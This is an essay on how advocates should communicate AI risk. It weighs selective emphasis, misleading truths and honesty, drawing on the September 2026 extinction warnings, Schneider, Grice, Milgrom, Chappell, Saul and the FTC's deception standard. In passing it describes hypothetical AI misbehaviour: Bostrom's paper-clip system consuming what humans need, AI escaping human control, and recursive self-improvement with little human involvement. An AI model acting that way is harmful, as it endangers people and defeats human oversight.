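# Should advocates give a balanced picture of AI or stress its worst dangers?

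## What the disagreement is about

People who think artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm have to decide whether to try to tell the public everything they believe about it, good and bad, or to talk mainly about the danger they consider gravest. Every advocate faces this choice. Climate scientists were arguing over it in the 1980s. The argument about AI reached a mass audience in September 2026.

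### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In his thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

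Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for making an AI cleverer than its builders do what they intend (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In a follow-up, he wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried instead about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement.

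Others in the field backed them. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, now warned that "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by 9 September and described the reaction as an "online panic". A day later the count had passed 150 million.

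Critics objected within days, for different reasons. Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had been vague. He named no project to shut down and no law to pass, which in her view made the post more likely to produce anxiety than change. Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thought the danger itself was overblown, because making bioweapons is hard, launching nuclear weapons takes several humans, and banks keep backups cut off from the internet. He also complained that AI insiders amplify every piece of confirming evidence "in ominous terms and without qualification". Reed Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worried that people who believed the warnings blindly would overlook other problems, such as economic and social upheaval.

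One critic wanted more detail, another wanted less alarm, and a third wanted attention for something else. Their criticisms raise two questions that apply beyond Coxon's case. When advocates sincerely believe that the worst outcome could happen, how much of what else they believe are they obliged to tell the audience? And does leaving it out help or damage their cause?

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers often state it as a personal probability, nicknamed p(doom). Jesse Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* explains p(doom) as the chance that the machines we are building will doom our species. The usual argument for taking the risk seriously doesn't assume the machine is malicious. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable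 system whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up everything within reach, including what humans need to live, because nothing in the goal gives it a reason to stop.

*Present harms* are harms that AI already does or is close to doing, such as job loss, bias, fraud and harm to children. An essay in the British magazine Prospect adds low-quality AI-generated content, the taking of other people's intellectual property, data centres' energy use and the growing power of a handful of companies. The border between the two groups is not sharp. For example, a terrorist who used AI to help make a pathogen might kill a great many people without any AI system escaping human control.

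The groups also differ in the evidence behind them. Economists can count jobs and police can count frauds, but there are no past extinctions by AI from which to work out a rate. The newsletter Big Technology therefore describes the 10% figure as guesswork that the percentage sign makes look mathematical, though it accepts that the people who offer the figure are sincere.

### Four kinds of one-sidedness

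Critics who call a warning "one-sided" or "alarmist" may have any of four things in mind.

An advocate may leave out AI's benefits. In his September thread, Coxon came closest to mentioning one when he predicted systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight", but he was describing their power. In November he told the news agency AFP that AI is "a useful technology", and The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he supports it overall. Nothing in the thread contradicts this, but someone who had read only the thread might be surprised to learn it.

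Stressing one danger over others is a separate matter. A speaker could describe every medical and scientific benefit of AI in detail and still mention extinction as the only danger. Albergotti objects to this kind of selection, and adding a paragraph on new medicines would not answer the objection. A campaigner can also make the opposite selection, by talking only about jobs and leaving out extinction.

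Exaggeration means making a danger sound larger, nearer or more certain than the speaker has reason to believe it is. It often happens in small steps, as when "could" becomes "will", or when a speaker gives the highest of several estimates and leaves out the rest. Audiences can also exaggerate on their own. Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade" means about 2030 and has no probability attached, while Hubinger's 10% covers the ten years to 2036. A reader who combines the two posts may remember a one-in-ten chance of death by 2030, which is more frightening than what either man claimed.

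It is harder to say whether Hubinger himself exaggerated, because that depends on what he believes and why. If he sincerely holds the estimate and it is far too high, he is wrong about AI but has reported his own view accurately. Sharp's charge of "confirmation bias" fits that case, since Sharp allows that the people he criticises may be sincere.

Last, a speaker may say something false. As a small example, the Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports in its list of key facts that Hubinger said *Anthropic* estimates the risk at more than 10%. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and the article below the list correctly gives the estimate as his own. Probably nobody meant to mislead, but a reader who stopped at the list would wrongly believe that the company had issued an official figure, which could affect how seriously they took it.

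Leaving out AI's benefits and overstating the probability of disaster are separate faults, and correcting one does not correct the other. A one-sided picture can also understate the danger. Coxon accused senior people of this, writing that they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. If that is true, the public had been getting a picture slanted towards reassurance before he posted anything.

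### Two meanings of balance

The obvious remedy for one-sidedness is balance, but people use that word for two different things.

One form of balance is equal time. In September, the news site Zeteo published an essay from each side on consecutive days. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-writer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the threat from AI is real. Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued for distrusting the people who describe that threat.

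The other meaning is weight in proportion to the evidence. Suppose that ninety out of a hundred people who have studied a question carefully reach the same answer, for good reasons, and ten dissent. In an hour's broadcast, equal time gives each side thirty minutes, and an uninformed listener may conclude that both answers are equally likely. Proportional weight gives the majority about fifty-four minutes and the dissenters six, which is balanced in this sense but can sound very lopsided. The two rules agree only when the evidence is evenly divided, and equal time misinforms more the further the evidence leans to one side.

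Proportion is the better guide to what is true, but unlike equal time, it requires a judgement about where the evidence lies. On AI and extinction, people dispute that judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can and should remain in control of. If Hinton gave a talk in strict proportion to the evidence as he reads it, and Narayanan and Kapoor did the same, the two talks would have little in common. Equal time may be a reasonable choice in such a case, though an editor may also choose it just to avoid the work of finding out who has the better argument.

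Another weakness of equal time is that somebody has to choose the sides. Big Technology complains that only two opinions were getting attention in September: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such talk is marketing. A programme could give those two opinions equal time and still leave out the view that the fear is sincere but the probability is a guess.

Neither meaning settles whether the time an advocate spends on an outcome should depend on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. Evidence bears on the likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thinks it will probably not happen, but may still feel that it deserves most of a speech.

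### Schneider's double ethical bind

The best-known statement of the advocate's problem comes from the climatologist Stephen Schneider. In October 1989 the magazine *Discover* published an interview with him about how scientists deal with the media. He later reprinted the crucial passage in *APS News*, a newspaper of the American Physical Society.

As scientists, he had said, "we are ethically bound to the scientific method", which means telling the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But scientists are also human beings who would like a better world, which here means working to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. He said that this takes broad public support, which requires a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he went on, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He said that no formula could solve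 this "double ethical bind". Each scientist has to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he hoped "that means being both".

Opponents of climate policy found the passage useful but seldom quoted all of it. The climate blog ClimateSight compares the original with the version printed in a *Detroit News* editorial. The newspaper's version drops the promise to tell the whole truth, the sentence about the double ethical bind, and the hope of being both honest and effective. It also drops the sentence about wanting a better world, so the next words, "To do that", no longer refer to anything in particular. The remaining words are all Schneider's, but they read like an explanation of why scientists must frighten people.

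Julian Simon, an economist who had long argued with environmentalists about whether the world was getting worse, went further. In the March 1996 issue of *APS News*, he quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", words that appear nowhere in the interview. After the issue went to print, Simon told the editor that the quotation was wrong. Schneider replied that Simon's replacement wording was also misleading without its context.

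Simon's version attributed words to Schneider that he hadn't said, and anyone with a copy of *Discover* could refute it. The *Detroit News* invented nothing, but its omissions misled readers about what he had said. The passage was about whether to leave out one's doubts, yet it became famous in a form that leaves out Schneider's.

Several commenters on ClimateSight read the whole passage, with the missing lines restored, and still found it troubling because the words about scary scenarios and unmentioned doubts remain, and the hope at the end does not cancel them. One argued that the public listens to scientists because it assumes the duties of science govern what they say, not because it cares about their political goals. Schneider answered that he had been describing the pressure of the soundbite, which he despised. "We have to" could describe what the media demand or excuse giving in to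 them, and the passage alone does not show which he meant.

In *APS News*, he lists remedies that he says the people who quote him also leave out. One is to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. Another is to write at several lengths, from editorials to articles to books, so that readers of the short version can look up the caveats. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are objective and which are subjective. And he urged them to warn audiences that "what to do" is a choice about values, whereas "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions.

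Hubinger's posts partly follow this advice. He marks the 10% as subjective by writing "I personally think", and in his follow-up about present models he referred readers to Anthropic's Risk Report, a longer document. The Hindustan Times and The Korea Times both reported that he thought the risk from current models was low, but CBS News reported the 10% without mentioning this. International Business Times, citing the BBC, reported that his first post had more than 10 million views, and most of those readers probably didn't go on to read the Risk Report.

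### The main positions

Some advocates want to describe the worst dangers plainly. Coxon, for example, complains about people who soften their phrasing, and Soares calls for plain speaking. On this view, the public cannot respond sensibly to a danger that experts describe only in softened terms.

Others would start with harms people already feel. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* describes lost jobs, wasted resources and wealth concentrating among the rich as a "slow motion disaster" that hardly anyone cares about. Jack Stilgoe, a science-policy scholar at University College London quoted in Prospect, fears that rules designed around "a future fantasy" would distract from governing the technology that exists.

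A third approach is to present benefits and dangers together. Il Foglio's *Why we won’t die buried under a mountain of AI-generated paper clips* (2026) says that the benefits are greater than the dangers, but that it would be "intellectually dishonest" to put the risk of enormous damage at zero. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help to develop a vaccine against it, and asks whether we should give up the vaccine out of fear of the virus.

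Finally, some people consider warnings of extinction mistaken or self-serving. Sharp thinks they are mistaken, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject both utopian and dystopian visions. Marx suspects self-interest, and some critics call the warnings marketing. These charges are separate, because a company could profit from a true warning and a researcher with nothing to gain could still be wrong. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own motives have been amplifying the attacks on those who give such warnings.

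The positions overlap more than the dispute suggests, because they address different questions. One is whether AI poses a serious possibility of extinction, and the other is whether advocates should open with that danger, which depends partly on their audiences and partly on what speakers owe them. A campaigner could accept Hubinger's 10% and still open with job losses, believing that audiences listen more readily to someone who starts with the audience's own troubles. Another could think 10% far too high and still want researchers who believe it to say so in public, where others can argue with them.

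## How true statements can leave a false impression

The *Detroit News* misrepresented Stephen Schneider using only words he had spoken. An advocate can likewise misrepresent a whole subject using only true statements, even without meaning to. If challenged, the advocate can fairly ask which sentence was wrong. There may not be one, even if the listener came away believing something untrue.

### What listeners fill in

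The usual explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that talk is normally cooperative. People expect each other to say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. Because listeners rely on these expectations, they take in more than the words mean. In one of Grice's examples, somebody asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest, but a listener who assumes that the remark about prison has a point may decide that he is the type to give in to temptation. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an *implicature*.

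The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an everyday example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. If she does have to work but is going to the party anyway, she hasn't lied, but her answer has left Alan wrongly thinking she won't be there.

Grice's account of conversation extends easily to samples of evidence. Suppose an advocate describes three tests in which an AI system behaved alarmingly.

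1. The advocate knows of more tests than three and chooses which to describe.
2. The listener hasn't seen the others. She assumes that the speaker is telling her what she needs in order to judge the system, and that a cooperative speaker would have mentioned any results pointing the other way.
3. She therefore treats the three tests as typical.
4. She concludes that the system is probably dangerous. If most of the other results were reassuring, her evidence doesn't justify that belief, though nobody has told her anything false.

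Strictly speaking, an implicature is something the speaker means. An advocate who never thought about the other tests has implied nothing about them, and the listener drew the conclusion herself. That may affect how much we blame the advocate, but the listener ends up with the same belief.

How firmly she makes the assumption in step 2 probably depends on who she thinks is talking. A standard objection to Grice's theory is that speakers often have aims other than exchanging information, and listeners know this. People at a rally don't expect the speaker to go through the other side's best evidence. They will put more trust in a researcher who has just resigned and seems to be reporting what he saw, so his omissions can mislead them more.

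Grice also noted that a speaker who doesn't want to be as informative as the conversation requires can openly "opt out", for example by saying that his lips are sealed. Speakers tend to mislead when they hold back without saying so. An advocate could opt out by saying "I'm only going to talk about how this could go wrong". This takes a few seconds and warns listeners not to treat what follows as a fair sample.

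True statements can also become misleading when other people put them in a new context. In slides for a talk, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2023) gives an example from the 2020 US presidential election. People who alleged fraud appealed to Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. Officials had reported Joe Biden's vote totals truthfully, and years earlier an expert had written, also truthfully, that a test based on the law was worth taking seriously as a check for fraud. But the law does not apply to the first digits of totals from single precincts, partly because precincts are so small. Saul points out that the expert's remark was not misleading in its original context but helped to feed a conspiracy theory once others had put it next to the vote totals. A reader who sees Coxon's "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger's 10% close together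 can be misled in a similar but milder way.

### How much the selection matters

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a laboratory tests an AI system that is either dangerous or safe. A dangerous system gives an alarming result in 60% of tests, and a safe one does so in 30%, because safe systems sometimes do odd things under artificial conditions. Assume too that, for either kind of system, the result of one test doesn't change the chance of an alarming result in another.

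An alarming result is then twice as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, so each result should double the listener's odds that the system is dangerous. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.) If the listener takes three alarming results as a fair sample, the odds are multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A listener who started at 10% would move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 8 to 9, which is a 47% chance.

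Now suppose that the advocate had ten results and picked three alarming ones. The listener has learned only that *at least* three of the ten were alarming. That happens about 99% of the time if the system is dangerous, but also about 62% of the time if it is safe. The ratio of the two is about 1.6, and multiplying the odds by 1.6 raises the listener's probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to only 15%.

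The advocate's words could be identical in both cases. The difference lies in how many results there were to choose from:

| Results from which the advocate picked three alarming ones | Odds of danger multiply by | A 10% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (no selection) | 8 | 47% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 32% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 10% |

With thirty tests almost any system would produce three alarming results, so hearing about three tells the listener practically nothing.

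A listener who saw all ten results would do better still, because reassuring results are evidence too. Each one multiplies the odds of danger by four-sevenths (40% divided by 70%). If exactly three of the ten were alarming, the full record would lower the chance of danger from 10% to less than 2%, while the listener who took the three at face value would have raised it to 47%. But if six of the ten were alarming, the full record would give 43%, and that listener would be nearly right. So selection does not always leave people with a false belief, but they can't tell from the speech whether it has.

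Selecting true results can mislead people just as well when the aim is to reassure them. If a company picks three reassuring results out of ten to report, a trusting listener lowers their estimate of the risk from 10% to 2%, while a listener who knew about the selection would lower it only to 8%.

### When listeners see through it

The listener in this example is naive, but economists have also studied listeners who are not. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who is paid on commission and has several pieces of data about his product. He can hide any of the data but cannot misreport them, because truth-in-advertising laws forbid it or because the buyer can check what he shows.

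Milgrom first assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In that case, the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase. He could always show everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy cannot be too optimistic on average, so if his opinion is never too low, it can never be too high either. In practice, the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman has no reason to hide it.

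If listeners knew that there were ten tests, and that the advocate had time to describe them all, they would assume that the seven missing results were reassuring. After hearing only the three alarming results, they would then lower their estimate to 2%, just as they would after hearing all ten.

But speakers seldom have time for everything, and Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's observations. The salesman shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those shown. The buyer loses information but isn't systematically fooled. The listener who reached 15% reasoned in this way. She knew there were ten results and that an advocate who could present only three would choose alarming ones.

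She could do this only because she knew the number ten. Milgrom raised the possibility that the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has, but he didn't explore it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* covers a related case, in which a seller's investigation of a product sometimes produces nothing conclusive. A seller who finds that the product is poor can then keep quiet, and the buyer can't distinguish him from a seller who found nothing. So even a buyer who reasons perfectly values the poor product a little too highly.

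Warnings about AI look more like this second kind of case. The public doesn't know how many experiments, incidents and arguments an advocate had to choose from. If he says nothing about benefits, that might be because he thinks there are few, because he thinks everyone knows about them, or because he had only ninety seconds to speak. Milgrom's buyer also knows he is dealing with a salesman, while the motives of a researcher who has quit his job are much harder to read. And Milgrom's theorem is about ideally rational buyers, so it can show how a careful listener should respond to silence but can't predict how a television audience will.

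Scepticism can also hurt an honest advocate. If she ran only three tests and all gave alarming results, her evidence justifies the full 47%, but an audience that suspects she picked those three from ten will stop at 15%. She can reduce that suspicion by saying how many tests she ran and where people can read the results, which is close to Schneider's advice to back up short statements with longer ones.

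### Moral misdirection

So far, "misleading" has meant leaving someone with a false belief about one thing. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell is concerned with what people end up believing about a subject as a whole, especially whether they lose sight of what matters most.

Chappell's opening example is a man called Don, who shares every news story he finds about violent crime by immigrants. Don ignores similar crimes by people born in the country and never mentions what immigrants contribute. His followers come to believe that immigrants are dangerous and do more harm than good. Every story may be accurate, but Chappell thinks this doesn't excuse Don, because he has led people to false beliefs that matter far more than the accuracy of any single story.

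Chappell calls this *moral misdirection*, and defines it as speech that "functionally operates to distract one's audience from more important moral truths". Such speech predictably makes the audience's moral beliefs less accurate when errors on important matters count for more, a measure he calls importance-weighted accuracy. The speaker need not intend this effect. Chappell suspects that most people who misdirect are negligent, because they want their own side to look good and don't consider what their audience will conclude. He doesn't treat every false belief as a sign of misdirection. A teacher who simplifies a subject may leave pupils with technically false ideas but a better grasp of what is important, and Chappell sees nothing dishonest in that.

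Chappell's vaccine example is closer to a warning about AI, since the dangers are real and some of the speakers are responsible officials. Someone who accurately lists a vaccine's side effects but leaves out the greater danger of catching the disease unvaccinated draws attention away from what people most need to know. Chappell makes the same charge against governments that suspended the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID vaccines over possible side effects when doses were scarce. He thinks they were in effect telling people that the vaccines were more dangerous than going without. He accepts that health agencies may reasonably want to protect the reputation of well-tested vaccines, but thinks they could have labelled the newer ones experimental and kept offering them, while reminding people that COVID was probably the bigger risk.

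He also says that a critic of something that may be good should work out what its supporters consider the most important truth about it, decide whether they are right, and tell the audience the answer. A critic who agrees with them should open and close with that truth and put the criticisms in between. A critic who thinks it false or unimportant should argue that openly, because no other criticism would be as useful.

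For AI, this rule has different consequences for different speakers. An advocate who wants to talk about fraud but expects AI to do far more good than harm should begin with the good. Coxon was warning that AI might kill everybody, so he could reasonably deny that its usefulness is the most important truth about it. He would not have to open with new medicines, but he would have to explain why the danger outweighs what AI's supporters promise, and a list of frightening facts would not be enough. A sceptic who privately thinks the chance of extinction is about 10%, but writes only about the silliest predictions, also misdirects readers.

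### Putting numbers on importance

Chappell doesn't give a formula for importance-weighted accuracy. One simple way to make the idea exact uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. For each proposition that matters, take the gap between the audience's credence and the credence that the evidence supports. Square it, so that large errors count for much more than small ones, and multiply by a weight for importance. Then add up the results:

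penalty = sum of weight × (audience's credence − credence the evidence supports)²

A lower penalty means a more accurate audience. In an example with two propositions and, again, invented numbers, the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that AI will bring large medical benefits and 0.1 that it will cause a catastrophe. After hearing a warning, the audience lowers its credence in the medical benefits from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises its credence in a catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.12. It is now nearly right about catastrophe but too pessimistic about medicine.

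| Audience's credences (medical benefit, catastrophe) | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with weight 20 on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the warning (0.7, 0.02) | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| After the warning (0.5, 0.12) | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| After a warning that spares medicine (0.7, 0.12) | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| After a panic (0.5, 0.5) | 0.250 | 3.29 |

The warning makes the audience less accurate if errors about catastrophe and medicine count equally, but more accurate if an error about catastrophe counts more than about 13 times as much as one about medicine. Two people could therefore agree on every fact here, including the speech's effect on its audience, and still disagree about whether the advocate misdirected anyone.

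The third row matters even to someone who cares mainly about catastrophe. Nearly all the penalty that remains after the warning comes from the damage the warning did to beliefs about medicine. An advocate who could warn people without doing that damage would cut the penalty from 0.098 to 0.018. We can't tell from these figures whether adding a sentence or two about benefits would achieve this, because that depends on how audiences respond.

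A heavy weight on catastrophe penalizes overestimating the danger as much as underestimating it, so the last row counts against exaggerating even a grave danger. In this example, the audience began 0.08 below the supported credence of 0.10. If the speech raises the audience's credence above 0.18, its belief about catastrophe becomes less accurate than before, whatever the weight.

Averages can also hide a failure. Suppose half the audience dismisses the warning and stays at 0.02, while the other half jumps to 0.22. The average is still 0.12, which looks excellent. But if we calculate each person's penalty and then average the penalties, the result is about 0.30 with the heavier weight, more than twice what it was before anyone spoke.

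### Who sets the weights?

The obvious objection is that the speaker chooses the weights. An advocate accused of frightening people about AI can reply that catastrophe matters twenty times as much as medicine, and could have said fifty if twenty hadn't been enough. Someone waiting for a new cancer drug might choose differently. How to identify the gravest danger is a large question, but it is fair to ask advocates to settle their weights before they know which speech those weights will justify. They should also keep probability out of the weights, because it is already in the credences, and giving an outcome less weight for being unlikely counts its improbability twice.

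Chappell admits that such judgements are contestable but thinks people should make them anyway. The difficulty shows in his own use of the idea against critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and to which he is sympathetic. One critic had complained that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, doesn't display the harms linked to its recommended charities prominently enough. Chappell replies that GiveWell covers them in its full reports, and that putting rare and indirect harms on the front page would mislead casual readers into thinking worse of the charities than they deserve. He may well be right, but he accuses the other side of obscuring the most important truth after deciding for himself what that truth is, and the critic could make the same accusation against him.

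A harder problem is the sincere zealot who believes, say, that the evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in catastrophe when it supports 0.1. He gives a speech that produces the panic in the last row of the table. Using his own figure and the heavier weight, he calculates that the speech has cut the penalty from about 15.5 to 3.3. Using the correct figure, the penalty has risen from 0.138 to 3.3. The formula is based on what the evidence supports, not what the speaker believes, so his sincerity doesn't excuse the speech. But the formula won't stop him either, because he can only apply it using his own reading of the evidence.

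Under Chappell's definition, if the zealot is wholeheartedly mistaken and really is trying to inform people, he has made an error but has not engaged in misdirection. Chappell is less sure about somebody who has the facts right but is wrong about which of them matter most, and suggests that whether this is misdirection may depend on whether the mistake is reasonable. That seems sensible to consider, because a person who has never seriously read the other side can be sincere and still be negligent.

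Chappell would ask all such people to argue openly for their ranking. He says he would give Don's political equivalents credit for honesty if they stated that their favourite grievance was the country's biggest problem and defended that claim. An advocate who says "I think extinction matters more than everything else AI will do, and here is why" gives listeners a claim to dispute, unlike one who posts a frightening story every day and never states the conclusion. Arguing openly won't make zealots correct, but it does make their mistakes easier to find. It also doesn't justify saying false things to create a true overall impression, which needs a separate defence.

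### Is misleading any better than lying?

Saul argues that many people are mistaken to feel that misleading someone is better than lying. Her article *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) concludes that, outside some special contexts, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. Jonathan Webber, a philosopher who disagrees with her, summarises her grounds as being that the two kinds of deception need not differ in intention or outcome, or even significantly in the means used. Webber (2023) also allows that a witness sworn to tell the whole truth may be a special case.

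Saul's book uses the example of Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". If the relationship had already ended, the present tense made his words true, but he still led listeners to think there had never been one. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, describes her reply to one of the stronger defences of such statements, which Jonathan Adler drew from Kant. According to this defence, a liar is fully responsible for the false belief, but someone who misleads shares the responsibility with the listener, who drew the inference. Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who keeps to safe streets and one who wanders through dangerous ones with a bulging wallet on show. The careless victim did more to bring the crime about, but we don't think his mugger is any less guilty.

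The reviewer doubts the comparison with mugging, because a misled person actively forms the false belief, whereas a mugging victim needn't do anything. Webber gives a reason to side with Saul. Conversation works only if listeners assume that speakers are cooperating, so the inference isn't really optional.

Saul argues that misleading seems better than lying because we confuse our judgement of the person with our judgement of the act. We think a little better of someone who takes trouble to avoid saying anything false, and this affects how we judge what they did.

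Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, defends the traditional distinction between lying and misleading by appealing to trust. Someone caught lying loses credibility in both what they assert and what they imply, while someone caught misleading loses it only in what they imply, so we can still get the truth from them by asking directly. His example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British home secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard would not give the answer he wanted people to infer, apparently because he was unwilling to lie. Viewers learned not to trust what he implied, but also that he would try hard to avoid a false statement.

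In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler also argues that lying is worse than misleading, on grounds of fairness. All speakers benefit from a convention of truthfulness, and only the liar breaks it. *Better lie*, a reply to the same debate, argues that misleading is worse because it exploits a greater trust. A liar needs us only to accept what he asserts, while a misleader also relies on our willingness to work out what he meant.

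Webber's argument is convincing for a conversation or an interview, where someone can ask a follow-up question. Webber quotes one from Adler that would be very good to ask an advocate: are there, to the best of your knowledge, other relevant facts? But most people who read a post with 110 million views can't ask its writer that question, so they mostly lack the remedy that makes misleading less harmful than lying. Saul's view therefore looks stronger for mass communication than for private talk. Her argument concerns deliberate deception, though, and gives no reason to judge an advocate who carelessly picked three bad examples as harshly as a liar.

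### The net impression

Advertising regulators have dealt with true but misleading statements for decades, and they have a working test. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does. To decide what an advertisement conveys, the FTC looks at its "net impression", examining "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

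Several details of the test carry over well to warnings about AI:

- An accurate text may not rescue a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers may not be enough either. In a notice in the Federal Register (2016), the FTC repeated that any necessary qualification must be prominent and unambiguous enough to overcome the misleading impression.
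- If reasonable people could take a claim in more than one way, and one of those ways is false, the seller is liable for the false one.
- Sellers don't answer for every silly misreading. The FTC's example is that a few people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.
- The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone if consumers understand whose opinion it is and what its limits are. It may act if people would reasonably take the opinion for a statement of fact.

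Hubinger's "I personally think" is the sort of wording favoured in the last point, but the Korea Times left it out of its list of key facts.

The FTC says that not all omissions are deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped consumers. Under its test, an omission is deceptive only if it makes something the seller did convey misleading. This is easier to apply than Chappell's test because it doesn't require ranking all the moral truths about AI. An advocate needs to ask only what a reasonable listener will believe as a result, whether that belief is false, and whether it would change what the listener does.

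When an advertisement's meaning isn't clear from the text itself, the FTC may look at how consumers understand it. An advocate could similarly show a draft to twenty strangers and ask them how likely the advocate thinks a catastrophe is, by when, and whether the advocate thinks AI is good for anything. If their answers differ from what the advocate believes, the draft needs work even if every sentence in it is true.

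The FTC wrote this standard for people selling products, not for political argument, so advocates can use it only as a rule they set for themselves. A consumer decides whether to buy a particular product, which makes it fairly clear what information is material. But a warning about AI may lead one listener to write to a legislator, another to change careers and another to lose sleep, and each needed to know something different. Coxon's thread, for example, left out that he supports AI overall. A reader deciding whether to worry could manage without that fact, but a reader deciding whether to back a permanent ban, believing that Coxon wanted one, needed it.

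## Whether a true impression excuses a false claim

A false statement can leave people closer to the truth. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a listener thinks the chance is zero. A speaker tells her that experts agree on 15%. Experts don't agree on that figure, but if she accepts it, her estimate is off by five percentage points instead of ten. By the standard of importance-weighted accuracy, the speaker seems to have helped her.

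Probably few advocates plan to make false claims. It is easier to imagine them learning that something they have been saying is wrong, and deciding that it doesn't matter much because the overall impression is right.

### The case for inaccurate claims

Teaching offers the most respectable precedent for excusing a false claim that leaves a true impression. Many schoolchildren learn that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom like planets round the sun. This is false, but a pupil who believes it knows more about atoms than one who has never heard of electrons, and can unlearn it later. An advocate may feel entitled to do the same with a public that knows little about AI.

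An advocate can also argue that readers forget exact figures. Someone who reads that a data centre will use 5.3 billion litres of water a year will probably remember only that it will use a lot. If that impression is true, a mistake in the figure seems to have done little harm.

People worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, have argued over whether to tell the public in slogans and short posts that "AGI is near". Defenders of the slogan wouldn't use it if AGI couldn't possibly be near. But they think most people would hear "we don't know, but it could be" as "we don't know", and ignore it. "AGI could be near" is only one word longer, so the argument for leaving out "could" depends on a guess about how listeners interpret it.

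The philosopher Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018). He uses the case of climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that believing otherwise is politically dangerous. According to Figdor's *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), part of his argument is that scientists often communicate through institutions. A panel's report, for example, may contain sentences that no single member would have chosen, so it is hard to say whose sincerity matters. Figdor thinks John's arguments look weak once we consider science journalism.

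Openness can also reduce trust. *Lying increases trust in science* describes a paradox in which transparency about good news raises trust in science but transparency about bad news lowers it. The article proposes fixing this by teaching people that science is fallible, so that bad news no longer shocks them, rather than through the apparent solution of having only good news, which might require lying.

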